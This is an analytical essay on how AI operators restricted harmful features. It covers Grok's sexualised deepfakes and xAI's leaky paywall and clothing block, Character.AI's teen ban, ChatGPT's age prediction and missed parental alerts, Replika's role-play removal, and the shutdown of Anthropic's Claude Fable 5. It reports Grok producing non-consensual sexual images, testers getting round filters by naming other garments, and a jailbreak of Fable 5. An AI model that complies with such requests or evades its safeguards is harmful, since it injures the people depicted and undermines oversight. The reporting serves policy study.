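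The Times ran 525,000 of these images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to classify whether a picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. It conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH rated 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, which is 65%, or about 3 million of the full set. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 overall.

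Because CCDH sampled at random, its 65% figure has a sampling error of less than one percentage point either way. Its range for the images of children is about 19,000 to 28,000. Definitions affect the estimates more than sampling error does. CCDH included men and children, and it counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Neither estimate could account for whether the person had consented. An earlier study by AI Forensics, described in Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, used 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images. The three studies' estimates therefore range from about two-fifths to two-thirds.

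Because such a large share of the pictures were sexualised, switching off the image tool would have blocked little legitimate use relative to the harm it prevented. By CCDH's figures, it would have stopped 3 million sexualised pictures over the 11 days and about 1.6 million others. Google had stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people over a much milder harm.

If Grok's image tool had been shut down, few users would have quickly found a similar substitute. TechSpot cites a study that counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour from Grok, and an average of 79 an hour from the other leading websites combined. Those sites might have grown, but none of them could post a picture directly under the victim's photograph on a large social network.

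### The paywall and the clothing block

xAI introduced the paywall on 8 or 9 January. When non-subscribers tagged Grok with an image request, it now replied that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images, and gave them a link to subscribe. Gold (2026), in *After ‘digital undressing’ criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok limits some image generation*, a CNN report, found that this applied only to tagging. Any user of X could still press an "edit image" button on a picture and have Grok alter it, and Grok's separate app and website still made images for free. The Verge found the same button on both desktop and mobile, according to Tech Brew (2026). Subscribers could go on tagging Grok as before, while non-subscribers could no longer use tagging even to ask for a picture of a cat.

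On 14 January, X's safety team said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", including for paying subscribers (Channels TV, 2026). The paywall on the account stayed. Wagner reports in *XAI blocks Grok from making sexualized images of real people after backlash* that subscribers could still make other images that complied with the company's terms. X also said it would stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing in countries where such pictures were illegal.

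| Restriction | Route | Output | Population | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paywall, about 9 January | Tagging Grok in a post on X | All images | Non-subscribers | Subscribers; the edit button; the app and website |
| Clothing block, 14 January | Grok's account on X | Edits putting real people into revealing clothing | Everyone | The app and website; slightly less revealing clothing |
| Country limits, 14 January | Grok, including on X | Real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | Users in countries where such images are illegal | Users everywhere else |

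The paywall reduced the number of images Grok posted publicly. Conger and colleagues report a significant fall but give no figure. Outsiders could not count the images people made privately in the app or on the website, so the fall could mean that users stopped making images or that they moved there.

Even moving image generation from public replies to the private app would have had some value. A picture that Grok posted under a woman's own photograph humiliated her in front of her followers, whereas one made in the app might never reach anyone but the user. But the user could still save the picture and post it on X, so the paywall made public abuse less convenient without preventing it.

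### What journalists could still make

A week after the clothing block, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account had mostly stopped putting women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. xAI had blocked specific garments, so users could get around the block by naming others, much as patients could still reach Google's liver summaries by typing another name for the test. Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

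According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, a reporter from The Verge found that Grok would remove his clothes in photographs for free in the app, in the chatbot interface on X and on the website, which did not require an account. The interface on X is separate from the account that people tag, so the block did not cover all of X either.

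Reuters ran the largest test, reported in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters gave the chatbot a series of prompts to find out when it would produce sexualised images of people without their consent. The reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, submitted photographs of themselves and others fully clothed, according to tech360.tv. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person.

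In a second round five days later, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts, according to Malwarebytes. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if xAI had changed nothing. The rates show that Grok usually complied with requests it should plainly have refused, but not how often ordinary users were still making such images, because the reporters wrote their prompts to resemble abuse. On X itself, Grok's public account was no longer producing the same flood of images, according to *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the Irish Examiner's version of the Reuters report.

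Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, according to Malwarebytes. Grok's failure was therefore probably due more to xAI's choices than to the limits of the technology. Gold reports that Musk had complained at a company meeting about the image tool's guardrails, and that three senior members of the safety team left in the weeks before the scandal. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a report that this team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A team of that size would have struggled to find and close every route in a week, which is a reason to switch off the whole tool first and reopen it piece by piece.

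### Payment as a deterrent

X defended limiting the Grok account's image tool to subscribers by saying that this helped to ensure that people who misused it could be held accountable, according to Moneylife's *X Disables Grok’s Sexualised Image Generation after Global Backlash*. The News Minute's *Grok restricts but does not shut AI image generation after pushback* points out that X holds subscribers' personal and payment details. Musk had already said that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The argument is that people whose names and card numbers are on file expect to be caught, so fewer of them will try, and the police can find those who do. A fee also puts off people who were only joining in a craze, which may account for much of the fall in volume.

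Identifying users deters them only if they expect someone to act on it. Fortune (2026) found it unclear how X would hold accounts accountable, and quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, who had called liability for AI-generated images murky. She considered the case new because the platform itself was generating the pornography. Many users had also tagged Grok publicly from their own accounts, so they were evidently not very worried about being traced. Anyone who was worried could use the website without an account. The paywall therefore mainly identified abusers who did not mind being identified, and did so after they had made the picture.

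Gold reports that a spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, replied that X had merely turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Payment doesn't make an unlawful image lawful, and a company that charges for the tool earns money from any abuse that continues, which gives it a reason to be slow in stopping that abuse. On 6 January, X's head of product had boasted of the highest engagement in the company's history, though without mentioning the images. None of this proves that xAI wanted to profit from abuse, but it makes the company's unsupported assurance about deterrence harder to accept.

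Payment status would be a good basis for a restriction if subscribers misused the tool much less than other people. Suppose instead that they misuse it equally often and make a fifth of all its pictures (both assumptions are invented). The paywall then blocks 80% of the harmful pictures and 80% of the harmless ones, so its coverage *c* equals its collateral loss *b*. Without displacement, the daily loss from the formula given earlier becomes

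(1 − *c*)*L* + *cV*

This is a weighted average of *L*, the loss from doing nothing, and *V*, the loss from disabling the system, so it cannot be smaller than both. If a restriction depends on a feature unrelated to the harm, the operator can therefore always do at least as well by leaving the system alone or switching it off. Displacement makes the restriction even worse. With the earlier values of *L* = 100 and *V* = 40, this paywall leads to a loss of 52 a day, compared with 40 for disabling the tool. A restriction on output that also catches 80% of the harm but wrongly blocks only 5% of legitimate pictures leads to a loss of 22.

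X could have tested its argument with its own records by comparing the share of sexualised pictures among subscribers and non-subscribers before the paywall began, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison. The result would have been hard to predict, because a fee discourages casual users but the people keenest to make these pictures may also be the most willing to pay.

Google also started with paying customers when it restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people, but it had replaced the image model first. xAI had not announced a fix when it limited Grok's image tool to paying users.

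### Restricting the picture instead of the customer

These pictures are harmful because they show a real person in a sexual way without that person's consent. Software can judge with some accuracy whether a picture is sexual and whether it started from a photograph of a person. It cannot detect whether the person consented, and Reuters' reporters got their pictures even after stating that the people shown had not. A restriction on output therefore has to cover everyone's photographs, including those of a user who wants to see herself in a bikini. She loses an amusement, but that loss is small compared with the harm to people who did not consent.

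The clothing block was closer to this than the paywall was, but xAI made it too narrow. The company could have refused any edit that removed clothing or made a pose sexual, instead of listing specific garments. Or it could have refused all edits to photographs of people for a few weeks, which would have removed the need for its software to classify clothing. That would have resembled Google's pause, and users could still have made landscapes, cartoons and pictures of animals.

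Where xAI applied the restriction mattered as much as how much it blocked. xAI applied the clothing block to one account on X, although the app, the website and the chatbot interface on X could all produce the same pictures. A filter that checked finished images from all of these sources would have closed the gaps that The Verge found. If the filter took time to build, xAI could have switched off photo editing everywhere until it was ready.

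Sexualised images of children do lasting harm, so xAI should have set a limit close to zero for them, even if that meant blocking legitimate uses. CCDH estimated that Grok had been producing about 2,100 such images a day. The paywall could not have brought that number near zero, because subscribers could still use the tool and several free routes remained open. xAI should have disabled the editing of people's photographs everywhere as soon as it knew about these images.

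### National blocks

The country limits followed each country's law, so whether a user could make a picture depended on where the user was, even if the victim lived elsewhere. If one country bans such pictures and its neighbour allows them, a user in the neighbouring country can still alter a photograph of a woman across the border to undress her, and the result can reach her friends and employer within minutes. Users can also disguise their location with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country.

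Malaysia and Indonesia went further and restricted access to Grok within their borders, as Wagner reports. A government cannot add a filter to a foreign company's model, but if it judges the company's own restriction inadequate, it can threaten penalties or cut off the service for its own population. India warned X of legal action unless it promptly removed unlawful material, according to The News Minute. A group of US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores.

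A national block covers every route to Grok, including the app and the website that xAI had left open. It also stops people from using Grok to write a letter or translate a menu, so for people there it is a shutdown. Like xAI's country limits, it stops people inside the country from making pictures but doesn't protect them from users abroad. Its larger effect may be to put pressure on the company. xAI announced the clothing block amid official inquiries in several countries, on the day California's attorney general opened one, but so many governments were acting that nobody can say how much any single one contributed.

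### The British and European investigations

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue, which include assessing risks before making significant changes to a service and quickly taking down illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, but only where that is proportionate and would prevent significant harm.

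Ofcom (2026) called the clothing block "a welcome development" and continued its investigation. That was sensible, because a restriction imposed in mid-January could not show whether X had assessed the risk beforehand. The restriction also did nothing about the pictures already in circulation.

Ofcom's investigation was still open on 14 October, when the regulator said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that X did not, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before a final decision. Ofcom also narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. It had found that users could see some pornography on X without proving their age, and X had since made changes to prevent this.

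Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's separate app and website because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots, so its powers had almost the same limits as xAI's restrictions. Ofcom says that after it raised the matter in January, the company, since renamed SpaceXAI, blocked people from using the separate service to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothing. The tests by The Verge and Reuters suggest that this block was incomplete or did not apply everywhere. SpaceXAI later also stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content made with the service's image tool. Ofcom obtained these changes by persuasion and says it will keep monitoring them.

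The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation is examining whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of building Grok into its service in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission can impose interim measures during the investigation if it considers X's remedies insufficient, according to The Paypers. It could in principle order a wider restriction before a final decision.

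By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced an outcome. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports under the Act and found that X had not mentioned Grok as a risk in any of them. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and described the controls as adequate. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave a built-in chatbot out of their assessments.

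An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the same week as Vergnolle's article. The ban restricts a kind of output, which fits this harm much better than restricting the tool to paying users. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones. By then, the Commission's investigation was more than ten months old.

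## Restrictions on users under 18

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, while adults kept the full service. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would withhold practical information about weapons from users it believes are under 18, and some details of past mass attacks from all users. Like payment in Grok's case, age is a fact about the user rather than the conversation, but it is more closely connected to some harms. Operators usually have to guess a user's age, and one that cannot tell children from adults may restrict everyone, as the company behind the Replika app did in 2023, which can also cause harm.

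### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI lets users create and talk to chatbots with personalities, called characters. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end these chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and then lower that limit, according to Fortune (2025). Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, also gives 25 November as the start of the ban.

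Character.AI acted after pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits that blamed its characters for harm to children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). In the best-known case, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, blamed the service for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Lawsuits do not show how common a harm is. Some independent evidence came from Common Sense Media, a US child-safety group, which tested Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and similar apps with experts from Stanford's medical school. Six months before the company acted, the group's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concluded that these apps posed unacceptable risks to under-18s. Such tests can show that an app will hold a harmful conversation with a teenager, but not how many teenagers have one.

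The company didn't need an exact figure to justify the ban, because the alleged harm included suicide, which cannot be undone. The ban also had an advantage over narrower restrictions in that it didn't depend on recognising dangerous conversations. A cap on conversation length like Bing's would have done little about teenagers' attachment to a character, since they could return to it the next day.

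The number of teenagers the restriction covered therefore depended almost entirely on recognising them. The company's own model estimates age from the type of characters a user chooses and other data, according to Techyes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. It may classify a 15-year-old as an adult if they like the characters that adults choose. Character.AI also planned to use outside services such as the identity-checking company Persona, and to fall back on facial recognition or government ID where those methods were not enough, according to TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025).

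Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that questions about these checks arose at once. Character.AI does not appear to have published how many minors the checks miss or how many adults they wrongly exclude. The company cannot reliably count its under-18 users from the ages they give, because that count omits minors who lied about their age, the users the ban is most likely to miss. Some teenagers may also have moved to Nomi or another companion app. The evidence supports imposing the ban, but nobody has shown how much harm it prevented.

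### When a harm depends on age

An age limit removes a feature for minors and leaves it unchanged for adults, so the operator has to judge correctly whether each group should have it. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot does 30 units of harm a day to minors, who get 10 units of value from it, and 20 units of harm to adults, who get 90. Leaving it open causes 50 units of harm a day, while disabling it loses 100 units of value. Excluding only minors loses their 10 units of value and leaves the 20 units of harm to adults, for a total loss of 30. But if the harm to adults were 120, excluding only minors would bring the total loss to 130, more than the 100 lost by disabling the chatbot, so the operator should disable it for everyone.

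On 30 October 2026, OpenAI decided that ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers if people could misuse it, even when the question looks harmless. OpenAI already prohibited help with violence for everyone and limited help that could lead teenagers to weapons, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). Teenagers can still ask how to prevent or de-escalate violence and how to find support.

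For all users, ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. "These limits apply regardless of a user's age or reason for asking," OpenAI wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. The company expected to start introducing the changes within weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI was facing a wrongful-death lawsuit and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised for not alerting police to chats connected with a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

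Applying the limit on details of past attacks to everyone makes sense, because a 19-year-old is as capable as a 17-year-old of imitating an attack or seeking the same notoriety. Most users lose fairly little, since they can still ask how an attack affected its victims and what the warning signs were, but historians and journalists lose more. As OpenAI acknowledges, the restriction won't stop people from finding the same details elsewhere online.

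The weapons limit is harder to defend on age alone, because an adult who hides a violent purpose behind a harmless question is at least as dangerous as a teenager who does so. The better argument is that withholding the information from adults would block many more legitimate uses, since hunters, locksmiths, crime novelists and people choosing a burglar alarm are mostly adults. OpenAI also argues that teenagers differ from adults in impulse control and in how they judge risk, which would make the same answer more dangerous to give them. Neither argument depends on people changing sharply at 18, and together they make the limit reasonable.

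The case for an age limit is strongest for sexual role-play. Adults can choose it for themselves, but an operator should not offer it to children at all. Whether the output is harmful depends largely on the user's age, regardless of the conversation's content.

### How age prediction works

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the usual times of activity and patterns of use. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about. None of these signals proves a user's age, since a teacher may also discuss middle-school homework every afternoon. If the model estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT turns on the teen protections, and OpenAI says it chooses the safer experience when it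 is unsure. An adult can have the protections removed by giving Persona a selfie or a government ID. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI stops predicting that user's age.

The model can mistake a minor for an adult, which reduces coverage, or an adult for a minor, which adds to the collateral loss. OpenAI can change how certain the model has to be, but reducing one error increases the other. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that the prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. The only published figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report about ChatGPT's planned "adult mode". According to Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, which relays the figure, the feature classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The only evidence of the opposite error is complaints, such as those in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's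 new age-detection feature is misfiring* from adults who were put in teen mode and saw proving their age as an invasion of privacy.

Even a modest error rate among adults can put many of them in teen mode. Suppose that 10% of users are minors, and that the model misses 12% of minors and wrongly flags 10% of adults. The 12% comes from a source, and the other two figures are assumptions. Out of 1,000 users, the model would flag 88 minors and 90 adults, so slightly more than half of the people in teen mode would be adults.

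Wrongly flagging some adults as minors may still be acceptable, because that error is easier to correct than the reverse. Adults placed in teen mode have a reason to report the mistake and a way to fix it, while teenagers placed in adult mode have good reason not to report it. OpenAI should therefore be quick to flag users as minors, as long as adults can prove their age easily and privately. Character.AI should be more cautious, because an adult it wrongly flags loses open-ended chat altogether, not just some topics.

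Tests by Common Sense Media suggest that ChatGPT misses far more than 12% of teenagers who open a new account as an adult. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and then wrote as young adolescents for seven days. They sent about 1,000 prompts on starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, in more than 160 chats. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but no account moved to the teen protections. If ChatGPT missed 12% of such accounts, each independently of the others, it would miss three out of three only about once in 580 attempts.

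Seven days may be too short for a model that relies on patterns of use over time, and OpenAI has since said that it strengthened the system to keep checking new signals. But a teenager can also escape the restrictions by opening a new account, which Consumer Reports lists as a way around ChatGPT's parental controls, along with using ChatGPT without logging in. Age prediction may therefore be weakest on the accounts that teenagers are most likely to use to avoid the restrictions. A statement such as "I'm 13" could at least lead OpenAI to ask for proof of age, since the chatbot had evidently understood it.

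### Parental alerts that came late or not at all

Recognising a teenager helps only if the teen protections work. For example, if OpenAI's systems flag a dangerous conversation, the company alerts parents who have linked their account to their child's. OpenAI's head of youth and families told Engadget that employees review every flagged conversation first and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

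Common Sense Media tested this on more than a dozen new teen accounts, each linked to a parent account. Testers played four teenagers in crisis, such as a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life and a 13-year-old who wanted to know how to cut herself more deeply. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

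The group received four alerts in its broader tests, which ran for weeks. Two came before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, its set of teen protections, in August 2026. One of these arrived three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. The two later alerts, from another account, arrived within an hour of the testing on those subjects. Alerts were rare compared with the number of prompts that psychiatrists had judged to call for crisis resources, which was 541 of 990 on the first account and 251 of 450 on the second.

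Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a disclosure is. But OpenAI told the group that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and argued that most of the testing may have ended before then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). This would also explain why only the older accounts, which had been linked for weeks, produced alerts.

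The three-hour requirement does not fully explain the missing alerts, because some of the new accounts had been linked for longer. How much those accounts prove depends on how many there were. If there were six, for example, and none produced an alert, the system could still catch up to 39% of such conversations (at 95% confidence), which would be well below what most parents expect. OpenAI added the requirement to its help page only after the tests, so a parent who linked the accounts during a crisis before then would not have known that alerts were still off.

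An alert reaches a parent only if OpenAI recognises the teenager, the parent has linked the accounts and the system flags the conversation. If these conditions hold in 88%, 25% and 50% of cases (the last two figures are invented), alerts reach parents in 11% of crises. The share of parents who link accounts may be the hardest to raise. Common Sense Media observed in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or don't adopt them.

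Restrictions on output worked better than alerts. ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role-play, though it still played a romantic partner when a tester asked, "Are you cheating on me?" On the 201 different prompts that called for crisis resources, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% before the August launch to 23% after it, while the share that involved a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen protections may not have caused either change.

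Common Sense Media called on OpenAI to bar teenagers from ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. The group's institute is partly funded by the OpenAI Foundation, which makes it harder to dismiss the criticism as a rival's. OpenAI had already argued against exclusion in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), reporting that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. Excluding them would take away more than Character.AI's ban did. Excluded teenagers could also return through accounts registered to adults, where they would have no teen protections. As long as age prediction misses such accounts, OpenAI would probably do better to repair the alerts and name a hotline in every crisis reply than to exclude teenagers. A California law that takes effect in July 2027 will require crisis referrals,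 parental alerts and age checks.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Replika, an app made by Luka, gives each user an AI companion. On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority cited risks to minors and emotionally fragile people, and objected that the app had no way to check users' ages. Around the same time, users in other countries noticed that their companions refused erotic role-play, which many adults had paid for.

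The order applied only in Italy and did not require Luka to remove role-play for adults elsewhere. The timing suggests that the order and the removal were connected, but Luka did not confirm this at first. Startup Daily reported that neither Replika nor Luka had responded to the Italian order or to claims that the features were gone. If Luka did want to protect minors but could not check users' ages, it had to either leave children exposed or restrict everyone.

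Many adults took the loss badly. Startup Daily described users grieving for a relationship, some of whom said their mental health was getting worse. A moderator of a Replika forum on Reddit acknowledged users' "anger, grief, anxiety, despair, depression, sadness" and gave them links to support, including a suicide-prevention forum. Such posts are evidence that severe distress occurred, but not of how common it was.

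De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used the removal as a natural experiment in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. They found that it led customers to feel that their companion's identity had ended, as if somebody had replaced it. This feeling predicted mourning and a lower opinion of the "new" companion than of the original. The researchers then ran experiments that supported the same explanation, which was a useful check because many other things could have affected users in the weeks around the update.

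In a smaller peer-reviewed study with similar findings, 29 Replika users aged 16 to 72 gave detailed written answers, and some described emotional breakdowns after an update changed how their companions behaved, according to The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies*. The study examined the app's romantic mode and included a 16-year-old, which also shows that the Italian authority's concern about minors was reasonable.

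The earlier formula counts the value of lost use but not the distress of losing something that people depend on. This distress is largest at the start, so an operator can treat it as a one-off loss. In the first example from that section, a throttle with 95% coverage reduced the daily loss from 100 to 11. If imposing it caused 500 units of distress, the reduction in harm would make up for that in six days. With a milder harm or lower coverage, it could take months. The Replika study supports warning users and removing the feature gradually. It doesn't support disabling a system instead of throttling it, because shutting the whole app down would presumably hurt attached users even more.

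Character.AI's falling daily limits gave teenagers four weeks to get used to the loss, but they also prolonged the exposure that the company had decided to end. Nobody has measured whether this gradual approach reduced distress. It would have been a poor choice for Grok's image tool, because the victims were people other than its users and would have gained nothing from a gradual approach.

In March 2023, Luka restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before 1 February. The cutoff did not depend on age, so it did not protect children who already had accounts. It did match the harm done by removing the feature, since newer users had not lost anything. In 2025, the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and that its age checks were still inadequate.

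### Adults who need protection too

A chatbot that endangers a distressed 17-year-old may also endanger a distressed 19-year-old. ChatGPT ends its teen protections once a verified date of birth shows that a user has turned 18, though the user is as vulnerable as the day before. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein says of humanlike chatbots in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), "It's not OK for kids, probably not for adults as well." The attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm to users in general. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

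One reply is that adults are entitled to take risks. OpenAI says that age prediction lets it "treat adults like adults", and the Replika users who lost a companion would probably agree. This is a good argument for letting adults choose role-play or read about weapons, but it is much weaker when someone is in a psychotic or suicidal crisis, because their ability to choose freely is in doubt.

OpenAI can also protect adults by restricting conversations instead of users. After a suicide case that The Decoder distinguishes from earlier ones involving minors, the company said it had updated ChatGPT to recognise and de-escalate crises, and that this would become the default. Ending chats when users fixate on violence also protects people of any age. But these measures depend on recognising the danger, and even on teen accounts ChatGPT gave no crisis resource in about a quarter of the cases that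 called for one.

It is therefore reasonable to add an age limit to the protections for all users, but it would be a poor replacement for them. If 30 of every 100 serious incidents involve minors (an invented figure), even perfect age checks would cover only those 30. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, on preventing violence, in early 2027. If the report included the number of serious incidents by age group, outsiders could judge how much of the harm an age limit can address.

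## Claude Fable 5 and the user restriction that could not be applied

In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Nineteen days later it reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide, with a new classifier that blocks some requests about computer security and passes them to an older model.

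### How a restriction on users became a shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same system with different safeguards. Anthropic rates that system above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, so it gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers to block dangerous security work.

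Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and that they asked him to raise it with the Treasury secretary.

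At 1 p.m. the next day, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A formal order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

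Lutnick demanded that Anthropic obtain a licence before sending either model abroad or providing it to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the extract in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the government's "deemed export" rule, giving a technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to provide the models to a German engineer in Boston, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for any breach.

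An operator's ordinary records are little help in applying such a rule, because a payment card or an internet address suggests where someone lives but not their citizenship. The rule is even harder to apply to business customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that requests also arrive through the API from companies' internal tools and autonomous agents. Anthropic may know which company sent such a request but not which employee.

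Even a good nationality check would have let many foreigners through. Suppose that Fable 5 had 150 million foreign users and that a hurried check wrongly passed one in 1,000 of them (both figures are invented). Then 150,000 people would have used the model without a licence, and Anthropic would have been liable for each of them. Anthropic could have closed both models and readmitted Americans as they proved their nationality. But it called the order a misunderstanding and hoped to restore access soon, so checking millions of passports probably looked like wasted work.

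Anthropic could restrict access by organisation much more easily. Some weeks earlier, the government had asked it to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order to allow Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic no longer had to separate colleagues at the same company by nationality, and it began restoring access to the listed organisations. Fable 5, which had no approved list, stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June.

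### What Anthropic could have prepared

Anthropic could hardly have expected an order about nationality, since this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. But it could have expected that it might have to limit access to a smaller, trusted group of users in an emergency. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues had recommended that developers prepare for this by agreeing on arrangements with critical customers. An operator could keep a list of organisations that have verified their staff and accepted responsibility for who uses the model. If it had to close the model to the public, hospitals and security teams on the list could keep using it.

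Such a list would have helped on 12 June only if it recorded nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls of that kind. An operator could offer individual users optional identity checks, as OpenAI does for adults whose age it has misjudged. Checking everyone would greatly reduce users' privacy to prepare for an order that may never be repeated.

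The inability to verify users, which turned a restriction into a shutdown, also causes legitimate security work to be blocked in normal times. Professionals who test a company's defences by attacking them, with its permission, make nearly the same requests as criminals, and a classifier can't determine from the text who is asking or whether they are authorised. Anthropic says it expects to block this work on Fable 5 until it has better controls for limiting access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

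Even with perfect passport checks, the order would have been a poor match for the harm it was meant to prevent. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick's stated fear was use of the models by military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Very few foreigners fit that description, so nearly all the people the order excluded were harmless, including users in allied countries. Anthropic already blocked access from adversary countries, according to Axios, so the order would mostly have added a barrier against agents who had evaded that block. An intelligence service that can evade it can probably also borrow an American's account. American criminals could also have kept using the jailbreak.

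### The classifier and the fallback model

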